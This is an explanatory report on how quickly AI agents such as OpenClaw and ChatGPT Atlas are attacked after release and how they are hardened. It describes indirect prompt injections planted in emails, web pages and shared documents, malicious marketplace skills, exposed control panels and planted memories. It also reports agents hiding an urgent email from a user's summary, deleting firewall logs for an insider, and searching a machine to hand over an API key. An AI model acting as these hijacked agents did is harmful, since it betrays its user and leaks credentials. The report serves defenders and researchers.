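# How quickly AI agents are attacked after release, and how they can be hardened

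## What an AI agent is and how its security after release is measured

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. An agent helping someone plan a trip can describe flights, as a chatbot would, and can also open the airline's website, fill in the form and pay. Agents now browse the web, sort email, write and run software, and answer customers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 62% of organisations were experimenting with AI agents.

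The same abilities make an agent worth attacking. A stranger who tricks an agent may get the contents of a mailbox or a payment, rather than just some bad text from a chatbot. How soon an agent is attacked after release depends partly on the attackers and partly on what counts as an attack, since people use the word "attacked" for everything from an automated probe to a theft.

### One ordinary request

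Suppose a user asks an agent to check the inbox and say what is urgent.

The model only takes in text and produces text, and ordinary software around it does everything else, including opening the mailbox. That software first combines the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes from earlier sessions (the agent's memory) and the user's request into one long text, which it sends to the model. The model responds with a line that names a tool, in this case the one that lists unread mail. The software recognises the line as a tool call and contacts the mail service using a stored login, usually a digital key that the user approved once. The mail service checks the key and returns the messages. The software adds them to the end of the same long text and sends all of it back to the model. The model may then call other tools, for example to open a message or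 look up a sender, and after a few rounds it writes the summary.

Official guidance divides an agent into similar parts. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, lists a model, tools, outside data sources, memory and planning steps. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which collected the views of 23 experts on how to report attacks on agents, also emphasizes whose identity the agent uses. An agent may act as the user, with all the user's rights, or under its own identity, with different rights. An inbox assistant normally acts as the user. The mail service cannot tell whether the user's wish or a stranger's text triggered a request, because the key is valid in both cases.

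An outsider can interfere with this request at four points. The simplest way is to talk to the agent. Only the owner should be able to talk to a private inbox assistant, but many agents answer customers or take part in shared chats. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and has permission to write anywhere on a company's machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, using its own permissions to delete logs that the insider has no right to delete.

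Sending an email also works, and the attacker needs only an address to do it. In one of the test scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues built, a fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user has little chance of noticing the omission, because although most agents keep a record of their tool calls, the record is long and few people read it.

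An attacker can also supply part of the agent. Users extend agents with add-ons, such as a calendar connector or a search tool, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns of "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under the same name as a legitimate one, or a similar name. A malicious add-on can do damage through its code, which may run with the agent's permissions, and through its description and replies, which go straight into the model as text. According to the same guidance, agents also choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

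The last way to attack an agent bypasses the model. The owner starts the agent, changes its settings and watches it work through a control interface, typically a web page or a network connection. If outsiders can reach that interface and its authentication is weak or missing, they can give the agent orders as if they were the owner.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Security engineers often compare the email trick with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Websites can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed-in value to the database separately, so that the value can never run as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued that this kind of fix can't be applied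 to language models. A model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the text so far, and it processes every part of that text in the same way. His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one string, so a hidden line in the CV asking for an interview can work as an instruction.

Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping each stretch of text in labels that identify it as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and by training models to give tool output no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these labels affect the internal activity of four models. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from a model's internal activity.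 Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the labels' effects. They then labelled messages from real users as tool output. Text that sounded like a user still registered as user text despite the tool label. The classifier put the average probability of "user" at 76–88%, depending on the model, and that of "tool" at no more than 20% in any model.

The effect carries over to behaviour. Ye and colleagues tried the same malicious request 1,000 times, varying the wording around it. They found that the agent complied more often when the request registered more strongly as user text.

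Their four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so it is an open question whether the largest commercial models distinguish the sources better. Ye and colleagues treat the confusion as a defect in how present models represent their input, which better design or training might repair, but David C thinks it may never be completely repaired. Newer models already ignore most crude attacks, though Ye and colleagues attribute this to training on familiar attacks, which would not help much against unfamiliar ones.

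OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an "unsolved" problem in a statement reproduced and annotated in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025). Willison, a programmer who has written about the subject for years, added that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%. That search can take little effort, since a model may respond differently to the same text on different occasions. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes that merely repeating an attack raises its chance of success.

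### Three kinds of attack, and how one leads to another

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's. It is direct when the attacker types it to the agent, and indirect when the attacker plants it in a page, email or file that the agent reads. CAISI calls the indirect kind "agent hijacking" when it causes an agent to take harmful actions.

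Tool misuse means making an agent use a tool it is allowed to use for a purpose its user did not intend. Marking the deadline email as read is an example, because the assistant is allowed to mark emails as read. Some lists define the term more broadly. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises a definition that includes ambiguous requests and excessive permissions, so an accident could qualify.

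Session takeover means gaining control of a running agent, along with its logins, history and permissions. SecurityBuzz's *The Hidden Risk of AI Agents Running on Your Laptop* describes one such case, in which researchers could send the agent prompts, read its replies, view its settings, list its connected devices and read the logs of its past use.

A single incident can involve all three, because the terms describe different stages of it. The inbox example begins as indirect prompt injection and ends as tool misuse. An attack can go further if the agent has more powerful tools. CAISI gave a test agent command-line access to a simulated user's computer and planted instructions to download and run an unknown program. The agent often complied. Once an attacker's program is running on the machine, the attacker no longer needs to manipulate the model and may be able to access any logins stored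 there. In a more direct attack demonstrated by Microsoft (2026), a browsing agent opened a hostile web page, which then connected to a control interface on the same computer. The interface trusted connections from that computer, including those made by the agent's browser.

Attackers can also reach an agent through its add-ons. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and an attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses. The attacker inherits the agent's permissions, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look normal because the actions came from a trusted agent. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

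### Probe, demonstration, compromise

A probe is a hostile contact with a system, whether or not it has any effect. In practice, observers usually have to guess whether a contact is hostile. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes an experiment with four honeypots, which are decoy systems that record who attacks them and how. These were made to look like unprotected servers for bare models rather than agents. Over 84 days they logged 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses, and about 79% of the requests only asked which models or which software version the server had. Many of the rest posed trivial sums, probably to see whether anything would answer. Some visitors tried to steal credentials or install software that mines cryptocurrency. But search engines and researchers also scan the internet constantly, and Elzer and colleagues caution against counting every contact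 as malicious.

A demonstration is a researcher's proof that an attack works, normally against the researcher's own accounts. It shows that the weakness exists, but not how often anyone will exploit it, and test conditions can favor the attacker. The contestants whom Dziemian and colleagues recruited could read the agent's conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The researchers therefore call their results an upper bound, not a measure of how often real attacks occur.

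A compromise is an attack that succeeds against a real victim. The US cyber agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited, which can include a flaw before it has led to any compromise. Under the rules in CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, scanning and researchers' proofs of concept do not count as exploitation, but an attacker's attempt does, even if the code ran only on a honeypot.

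### Four time spans

Claims about how fast agents come under attack rest on four different measurements.

| Time span | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | What mostly moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going online to first probe | the agent becomes reachable from the internet | a first hostile contact arrives | the amount of automated scanning |
| Launch to first public demonstration | the developer releases the product | a researcher publishes a working attack | how many researchers look, and when they choose to publish |
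| Disclosure to first exploitation | details of a flaw become public | someone observes an attacker using it | how easy the flaw is to use, and who is watching |
| Report to fix | the developer learns of the flaw | the developer ships a repair | the developer's speed and the difficulty of the repair |

These measures can give very different times for the same agent, as a hypothetical case shows. An agent goes online one morning, and a scanner finds it ten minutes later. That afternoon a researcher tricks it and tells the developer. The developer ships a fix three weeks later, and the researcher then publishes the attack. Two days after publication, a criminal uses the flaw against someone who has not installed the update. The time to first probe is therefore ten minutes, to first public demonstration three weeks (though the researcher needed only an afternoon), to a fix three weeks, and from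 publication to first exploitation two days. These times measure different things, so it would be meaningless to average them or to compare one agent's ten minutes with another's three weeks.

Each of the spans also has its own flaws. An agent that outsiders cannot reach may never receive a probe, however weak it is. Exploitation can come before disclosure, which makes the time between them negative. A shipped fix protects only those who install it.

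Some agents are not broken while they are being observed, and leaving them out makes the typical time to a break look too short. Suppose ten agents launch in the same month, researchers break three of them within a day, and the other seven are still unbroken after a year. People will repeat the figure of a day or less, which describes only the three that broke. The median for all ten is more than a year.

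### Who produces the evidence

That arithmetic matters because almost nobody writes up the seven. People publicize a successful break-in on launch day because a talk or blog post about it builds their reputation. They have little reason to write up a week of failed attempts, which brings no such recognition and proves little, since somebody else might have succeeded.

Much of the evidence also comes from security companies that sell protection for agents, so they have a commercial interest in how serious the threat appears. OWASP (2025), an open community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, drew on more than 100 contributors for its first list of risks to agents. One of the list's leaders works for the security vendor Tenable, and the announcement includes endorsements from several security firms, one of which goes straight from describing the threats to promoting its own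 product. These commercial ties don't make the list wrong, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend OWASP's work as a starting point for planning defences. But the ties are a reason to check whether a vendor's "attack" was a probe, a demonstration or a compromise.

AI laboratories are in the best position to know how agents are attacked, because they can watch traffic across all their users, but they choose what to release. Governments have less to sell, but they also use some commercial data. CISA has told SecurityWeek that it buys threat-intelligence subscriptions, which include honeypot data. Some studies combine academic, commercial and official work. The security firm Gray Swan AI led the study by Dziemian and colleagues, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes. Some of the laboratories whose models were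 tested helped to sponsor it. The organisers hid the models' names from contestants, which at least kept brand loyalty from affecting the results.

Real compromises, by contrast, are probably underreported. Victims may never notice an attack that leaves no trace in the agent's final answer, and those who do may have no duty to report it. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents only when they cause certain kinds of harm, so a hijacking that causes no such harm need not be reported under the Act. They also find a large academic literature on attacks but relatively few documented incidents. They suggest this is because criminals still prefer phishing and stolen passwords, which are cheaper and more reliable. That may well be right, but underreporting would produce a similar gap.

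## OpenClaw: probed within minutes of going online

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that people run on their own computer or a rented server and talk to through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. It is one of the better-documented cases of an agent being attacked, because its code is public and outsiders can check what its developers changed and when.

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 as Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic asked for a different name, and Steinberger changed it to Moltbot on 27 January 2026, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. Three days later the project became OpenClaw.

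OpenClaw spread very fast after two fairly quiet months. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz's analysis for the security-ratings company Bitsight, counted almost 1,000 copies on the public internet between 1 and 27 January. By 31 January, Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted more than 21,000. In February, Steinberger joined OpenAI and the project became a foundation with OpenAI's support. By then it had 200,000 stars (roughly, "likes") on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*.

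The project's name changes caused the first trouble. While Steinberger was renaming its accounts, strangers took the old GitHub and X names within seconds, Cruz reports, though he soon got them back. Others registered lookalike web addresses and posted a copy of the code under a nearly identical name. The Stack adds that someone published a fake Clawdbot extension for a popular code editor that installed remote-control software. These were ordinary impersonation attacks that didn't depend on any flaw in the agent.

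People gave the agent a lot of access, which was much of its appeal. *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* (Underhill, 2026) reports that it could run commands, read and write files, and manage email and calendars. Users could also connect it to smart-home devices, a web browser or their employer's code. A program called the gateway linked the chat apps to the model and the tools, and included a web page from which the owner controlled the agent. The gateway also held unencrypted digital keys to the connected services, along with the full history of the owner's conversations.

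As a test, Cruz asked Bitsight's own copy of OpenClaw for its configuration file. The agent returned the file without the key to the company's Anthropic account. When Cruz asked again, it searched the machine until it found the key and handed it over. Anyone who can talk to such an agent can therefore get more or less anything it can reach. Steinberger had warned that "most non-techies should not install this", and the installer also displayed warnings, but many people clicked through them.

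### The Pillar honeypot

In late January the security company Pillar put a decoy OpenClaw gateway online. The first probes arrived within minutes, and within hours some visitors were sending requests in the gateway's own format, according to *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026).

Some visitors tried prompt injection. The more skilled ones ignored the model and targeted the control interface. They posed as the official control app, or asked to connect under an older version of the protocol that had weaker login checks. One visitor seemed to follow a checklist, confirming that the gateway was real, listing its agents and past sessions, and then asking for the file that contains the keys. Requests for a list of connected devices made up 16% of all traffic. Fogel and Cohen suspect these visitors hoped to move from one machine to the next.

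Fogel and Cohen compared the requests with OpenClaw's source code and concluded that the attackers had read it. This is convincing for part of the traffic, since several requests matched real, fairly obscure functions. But some visitors tried to run commands through a function that the gateway doesn't have. Fogel and Cohen think those attempts came from a general scanning kit aimed at a flaw in a different AI tool, with OpenClaw's file locations added. Other visitors only requested a version number. The decoy seems to have drawn both attackers who knew OpenClaw and people scanning indiscriminately.

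Pillar's breakdown of the traffic lists only seven addresses. One sent 67% of the traffic and the next busiest sent 13%. Fewer than seven people may have been involved, since one person can use several addresses. Fogel and Cohen don't give the total number of requests or say how long the decoy ran, so readers can't calculate a request rate. The data also come from a single decoy, run by a company that sells protection for AI agents.

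The "minutes" count from when the decoy went online, by which time OpenClaw was already famous. They don't show how long the first users went unnoticed in November, when scanners had little reason to look for the program. A decoy also can't show how often the same attempts worked on real gateways. Fogel and Cohen write that the requests for the older protocol suggest attackers are finding unpatched copies, but attackers could send the same requests without finding any. Cruz's article cites the same honeypot as proof that exposed agents attract attackers, so both reports rely on a single observation.

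*Scanning for AI Models* (Bruneau, 2026) reports more modest activity on one sensor in DShield, a network from which the SANS Internet Storm Center pools reports. On 10 March, the sensor began to receive requests for files in which OpenClaw, Claude and other AI tools keep their settings and passwords. Bruneau recorded 52 of these requests by 13 April, or about three every two days. The wider DShield database contained reports of only one address making such requests. That address had been scanning Bruneau's sensor for ordinary web services since 29 January, so its operator had probably just added AI tools to an existing list of targets.

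Bruneau's numbers are consistent with Pillar's because the two measured different things. Bruneau counted searches for files left on a web server by mistake, while Pillar's decoy answered like a real gateway, so visitors had reason to go further. But in both cases most or all of the activity came from one address. A single busy scanner can reach a new machine within minutes, so a quick first probe is weak evidence that many people are attacking.

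### The two faults in the gateway

Both faults that attackers were looking for arose because the developers designed the gateway for use from the computer it runs on.

One concerned the gateway's login, which required no password or token (a long random string that serves as a password) unless the owner had set one. That does little harm on a laptop that nobody else can reach, but on a rented server with a public address it let anyone in.

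The other fault was in how the gateway identified its owner. It required no login for connections from its own machine. Many people who wanted to reach their agent from elsewhere put a reverse proxy in front of it, a program that receives outside traffic and passes it on. Connections then reached the gateway with only the proxy's address, and because the proxy ran on the same machine, the gateway treated every visitor as local. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester, reported this fault to the project.

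The developers fixed both on 26 January 2026. They made a login compulsory, removed the setting that allowed the gateway to run without one, and changed how it handles traffic that arrives through a proxy. Fogel and Cohen found seven security changes made to the code between 13 and 26 January, so the developers had begun hardening it before the publicity peaked.

Owners still had to install the new code. The release notes for the first version called OpenClaw mention the removal of the no-login setting, and Cruz first saw that version online on 30 January. Cruz also noticed that the number of Moltbot copies kept rising after the project had dropped that name, and Bitsight could not identify why. A compulsory login also gives little protection if the password is weak, and the gateway accepted a single letter as a password.

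### How many agents were exposed

Three companies that scan the internet published counts of exposed OpenClaw instances within about ten days of each other. Articles such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported the largest count, from SecurityScorecard.

| Source of the count | Period | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January 2026 | 21,639 | control pages whose title contained one of the two older names |
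| Bitsight (Cruz) | 27 January to 8 February | more than 30,000 | every distinct copy seen at least once in daily scans of the default port |
| SecurityScorecard (Infosecurity Magazine) | published 9 February | 40,214 | copies found at 28,663 internet addresses |

Much of the gap comes from the method. Censys counted on a single day, and its search left out pages with the new name, which had existed for only a day. Bitsight added up thirteen days, so its total includes copies that their owners had switched off long before the end. But it checked only OpenClaw's default port (a numbered channel for network traffic), which owners can change. SecurityScorecard counted copies separately from addresses, and its figure of 28,663 addresses is close to Bitsight's. The number of users was also growing throughout, so the counts would have differed even if all three had used the same method.

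They also disagree about why so many gateways were reachable. According to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026), SecurityScorecard blamed the defaults and found that OpenClaw accepts connections from any network unless the owner restricts it. Censys found that it listens only to its own machine by default. Cruz's account of the installation fits Censys's finding better. The installer asks where the gateway should listen, and a user who opens it to other machines gets an error message and has to work around it. Many did, often on cheap rented servers, because they wanted to use their assistant from anywhere and some online influencers recommended this setup.

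"Exposed" also covers very different situations. Vectra AI's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* distinguishes between agents that anyone can reach over the internet, agents that a scanner can identify as OpenClaw, and agents that anyone can control without logging in. Most of the pages that Censys found still required a token, so a stranger could try to guess it or look for a flaw, but could not immediately control the agent.

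It is hard to say how many of them had such a flaw. SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 copies as open to remote code execution, which lets an outsider run programs on the machine. Press reports said 63% of all copies were vulnerable, while SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4%. The 12,812 copies amount to 32% of the instances, or 45% of the addresses if each copy had its own. The 63% may refer to a smaller early total or to a wider class of flaws. The percentage could also have changed between articles, because the company's online dashboard updated every 15 minutes.

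Even a vulnerable agent may never be attacked. The closest figure to a count of actual break-ins is the 549 copies, about 1.4% of the total, that SecurityScorecard "correlated" with earlier breach activity. SiliconANGLE took this to mean that some of the environments had already been compromised. That may be true, but a server may have been breached for reasons unrelated to the agent that someone later installed on it, and cheap hosting addresses pass from customer to customer.

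Some of the publicity was wrong. Cruz discovered that a widely circulated map said to show where OpenClaw agents were located actually showed terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

### Four demonstrations in ten days

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. In a short investigation published on 9 February, MITRE (2026) described four attacks on OpenClaw, dated between 25 January and 3 February. All four were demonstrations by researchers, and together they cover most of the ways into an agent.

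The earliest entry concerns the open control panels. O'Reilly found hundreds of them on the public internet. Through them, an attacker could read the keys to connected services and, by typing into the chat window, get the agent to run commands with full rights inside its container, a partly isolated environment. PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry, *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, labels the case an "exercise". MITRE dates the case to 25 January, a day before the developers fixed the proxy fault that O'Reilly had reported.

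A day later O'Reilly turned to OpenClaw's add-ons, called "skills". These are packages of written instructions, sometimes with code, that users share on a marketplace called ClawHub (at first ClawdHub). O'Reilly uploaded one named "What Would Elon Do?" that contained a hidden instruction to run a command. According to MITRE's summary, it was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour, though that doesn't necessarily mean thousands of people fell for it.

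O'Reilly told The Stack about faking the 4,000 downloads. ClawHub did not check for repeat downloads by the same person, so a simple script could inflate the count. 404 Media and the detailed entry in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) report the same. O'Reilly wanted to find out whether a high number would attract real users, and 16 developers in seven countries downloaded the skill within eight hours, according to Paubox.

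Those 16 people came to no harm, as the skill contacted O'Reilly's server and displayed a warning. According to MITRE's entry, it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which first asked the user for permission. The request included a web address that resembled ClawHub's, and the user agreed. O'Reilly argues that people who see such requests all day stop reading them. Coinlive later reported that the same skill had stolen passwords and cryptocurrency and caused real losses. This contradicts O'Reilly, 404 Media and MITRE, and Coinlive identifies no victims. Someone may have published a harmful copy under the same name, but Coinlive offers no evidence of that either.

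The third attack, dated 1 February, needed one click on a link. OpenClaw's control panel accepted a server address from the link without checking it, and sent that server the owner's login token. The hostile page could then use the victim's browser to reach the gateway, log in with the token, switch off the confirmation requests and the sandbox, and run commands on the computer. The sequence took milliseconds. It also worked on agents that were not reachable from the internet, which the exposure counts would not include, because the victim's browser could reach them locally.

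Two days later the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated an indirect prompt injection that persists across sessions. A user asks the agent to summarise a web page. The page contains text that imitates the labels OpenClaw uses to separate the user's messages from tool output, so the model mistakes part of the page for a request from the user. The attack exploits, in a real product, the confusion that Ye and colleagues measured inside models. The agent runs a script from the page, and the script adds a few lines to a file that OpenClaw includes in the model's instructions at the start of every session. After that, even an ordinary greeting from the user makes the agent fetch new instructions from the attacker's server, whether or not the web page is still open.

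The four attacks call for different repairs. The developers could fix the panel faults and the one-click flaw with ordinary code changes. ClawHub could count downloads properly, though it took some time to do so. The web-page injection depends on how language models read text, so the developers could only limit the damage.

### Malicious add-ons

Criminals were using the marketplace at about the same time as O'Reilly. The security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which it attributed to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc. By 16 February, the number of malicious skills had risen to 824, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The malicious share had therefore fallen from 12% to at most 8%. Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research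 team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

The skills in the main campaign posed as software people wanted, including 111 cryptocurrency tools and 57 YouTube utilities. Another 29 had names that someone might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own software. The instructions used an old trick, listing another program as a requirement and telling the user where to get it. On a Mac, that program was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month and which collects saved passwords, browser data and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

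This campaign tricked users into installing the program by hand. It needed no prompt injection, and even a perfectly robust model would not have prevented the installation. Two of the remaining six skills did what they promised, but a line hidden among hundreds of lines of working code gave the attacker control of the machine during normal use. Another, disguised as a weather tool, copied the agent's file of keys and sent it off the machine.

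ClawHub's defenders responded quickly, with mixed results. On 2 February VirusTotal (2026), a widely used malware-scanning service, announced that it could now analyse OpenClaw skills with a language model that summarises what each one does. The download counter that O'Reilly had manipulated in January was still open to abuse in March. The security company Silverfort faked more than 20,000 downloads and reported the problem on 16 March, and the project fixed it in under 24 hours, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts*. In June the press reported new password-stealing skills, for example in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Around the middle of the year the security consultancy Trail of Bits announced that it had got past ClawHub's detector for malicious skills.

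### The evidence of actual victims

Some people almost certainly lost passwords or money to these skills, because the malware was real, the skills were public, and one of the attackers' servers was still responding when Koi contacted it. The number of victims is unknown, and Koi gives no figure. Paubox reports nearly 7,000 downloads for one malicious uploader's skills, but anyone could inflate ClawHub's download counts at the time, and the uploader had an obvious reason to. Even users who did download a skill may not have installed the extra program.

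There is less evidence of attackers taking over exposed gateways. *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, refers to confirmed exploitation and system takeovers in several countries, but it names no victim and its text is labelled as AI-generated. In February, Jeremy Turner, SecurityScorecard's head of threat research, only predicted that somebody "will try to make a botnet" (a network of hijacked machines) out of the exposed agents.

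The public record includes thousands of exposed agents and at least hundreds of malicious skills, but very few people who can be shown to have lost anything. Some break-ins may have gone unnoticed or unreported.

### The state of the project in late 2026

Security researchers kept finding flaws in OpenClaw, partly because so many were looking. In February, Fort reported that the security company AISLE had used an AI system to find and help fix 15 flaws in about two weeks. On the OpenClaw blog, Steinberger counted 1,309 reports of security flaws between 10 January and 30 April, or about twelve a day. The project accepted and published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. It rejected 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical. Steinberger complained that many reports showed only that the agent could run commands, which it is meant to do.

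OpenClaw's maintainers decide what counts as invalid, based on what they think the software is for. It is built for "one trusted person per agent", so they do not consider it a flaw if the owner lets strangers talk to the agent and the strangers misuse its tools. Steinberger responded similarly to a two-week trial in which researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents, and added that the researchers had switched the guardrails off. This position is reasonable for a personal assistant but harder to defend when companies put the agent into a shared chat, as some now do. Steinberger advises those companies to run separate agents with separate credentials.

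By then, releases no longer depended on Steinberger alone, automated tests ran on every proposed change, and the developers were moving passwords out of places where they might leak through the model or a log. They had also moved functions out of the core program into optional plug-ins, which left less code for an attacker to target. Screening let through some skills it should have caught and flagged others by mistake. In one month the team dealt with about 460 appeals from authors whose skills the automatic filter had wrongly flagged.

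In September Trail of Bits completed an audit of OpenClaw under a programme run by OpenAI, Steinberger's employer. The audit confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarises the project's own announcement. The developers fixed everything that needed action. These flaws differed from January's open access. Several arose when an agent handled a request in many steps and the limits on the original request were lost along the way, or when a task already under way kept using someone's access after it had ended.

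Another flaw emerged after the audit. On 26 September, five days after ClawBeat's summary, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed a high-severity missing permission check in the part that connects OpenClaw to Slack. In November, Perry's opinion article *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (2026) still treated the agent as a major challenge for companies.

Much of the remaining risk comes from how owners set up the agent. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises a hobbyist's October test of a recent version on a Mac mini with a small model. The agent refused one request to create a file outside its assigned folder, but it read, changed and deleted other files outside that folder. The sandbox was off, and OpenClaw's built-in security check had flagged this as a critical problem before the test began.

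## ChatGPT Atlas and other browser agents: tricked on launch day

OpenClaw's users had to set up their agents themselves, and much of the trouble came from how they did it. A browser agent needs little setup. It reads pages, clicks and types inside an ordinary web browser, where the user has often already logged in to email, a bank and an employer's systems.

When someone logs in to a website, the site stores a small file called a session cookie in the browser, and the browser sends it with every later request to identify the user. An agent working in that browser sends the same cookie, which serves the same purpose as the inbox assistant's stored key. An attacker who controls the agent therefore doesn't need the user's password.

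A browser agent also weakens the same-origin policy, one of the web's oldest protections. The policy stops code on one website from reading what the user has open on another, so a hostile page can't read the user's email in another tab. An agent that reads both pages can carry information between them. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* describes tests of seven browsers and assistants in January and February 2026. In one scenario, the agent reads a sensitive page along with an advertisement embedded in it, so instructions in the ad can reach the page's contents through the agent. The researchers conclude that in such cases the separation between sites is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

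### The first week of Atlas

OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a Mac browser with ChatGPT built in, on 21 October 2025. Paying customers could switch on a preview of agent mode, which carries out whole tasks, such as planning meals and adding the groceries to an online shopping cart.

OpenAI limited agent mode from the start. According to its release notes (*ChatGPT Atlas*), the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, open other programs or use saved passwords. It also could not read or write ChatGPT's memories of earlier conversations. These limits protected the user's computer fairly well but did little to protect the web accounts the user was logged in to.

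The first criticism came within hours of the launch from Brave, which makes a competing browser with its own AI assistant. *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brave published a post about attacks on AI browsers in general. Its examples came from Perplexity's browser Comet and a smaller one called Fellou, so Brave had warned about Atlas but not yet demonstrated an attack on it.

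By the morning of 23 October, Nolan had reported that several social media users had posted working attacks on Atlas itself. The article gives no times for the posts, so the earliest may date from launch day or the day after.

In one of these, an unnamed user built a web page whose buttons copied a link to the clipboard when clicked. When the agent clicked one, the link replaced whatever the user had last copied. A user who later pasted without looking could end up on a fake login page that collects passwords and one-time codes. The attack worked because the agent and the user shared one clipboard, and it didn't require the model to mistake data for instructions. OpenAI's update of 28 October, a week after launch, gave agent tasks a clipboard of their own. The release notes don't mention the demonstration, but the change addresses the same problem.

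Other researchers used ordinary indirect prompt injection, hiding a few words in a shared Google Doc to change the agent's behaviour. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, mentions the demonstration but doesn't name the researchers or explain what they got Atlas to do, so it is hard to judge how serious it was.

On Friday 24 October, the security company NeuralTrust described an attack through Atlas's address bar, which accepts both web addresses and requests to the agent. Atlas has to work out which one the user has entered. The Hacker News' *ChatGPT Atlas Browser Can Be Tricked by Fake URLs* (2025) explains that NeuralTrust disguised instructions as a web address, and Atlas treated them as a request from the user. The attack depends on the user putting the false address into the bar, but Atlas trusts text entered there more than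 text on a web page.

The security company LayerX announced the planted-memory attack on 27 October. A hostile page could make the victim's browser send ChatGPT a forged request that added the attacker's instructions to the victim's memories. Those instructions could then take effect in a later conversation. OpenAI had barred agent mode from accessing memories, but the forged request did not go through the agent.

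None of these accounts reports a victim. The speed is also less surprising because Brave had published the same general kind of attack against Comet in August, so people could try it on Atlas as soon as they could download the browser.

### What OpenAI relied on at launch

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, responded on 22 October with the statement that called prompt injection unsolved. He wrote that OpenAI had rewarded the model in training for ignoring malicious instructions and had added systems to detect and block attacks. He also described what would protect people if those measures failed. Willison, who had complained that OpenAI said too little about the problem in its launch announcement, went through the statement point by point.

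Willison liked OpenAI's plan for rapid response. The company can watch for new attacks across all its users and block each one for all of them soon after spotting it. A successful attack should therefore stop working fairly quickly, but the plan doesn't protect the people hit before then.

Logged-out mode also won approval. The agent browses without the user's cookies, so an attacker who hijacks it gets no access to the user's accounts. But many of the tasks people want an agent to do require an account. For those, Stuckey recommended giving the agent narrow tasks on very trusted sites. He said that asking it to add ingredients to a shopping cart is safer than asking it to review emails and do whatever they require. Willison objected that this hands a security decision to users, which is "an unfair burden to place on almost any user". The advice about trusted sites is also hard to apply to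 email, because even a trusted mail provider delivers messages from strangers.

Atlas was supposed to enter "watch mode" on sensitive sites, pausing unless the user kept its tab in view. Willison tried this with GitHub and an online bank, and the agent kept going even after Willison switched to another application. This was one quick test the day after launch, and OpenAI may not have counted those pages as sensitive. Willison thought the idea was reasonable in theory, like a driver-assistance system that requires hands on the wheel, but wanted to see it work before giving it any credit.

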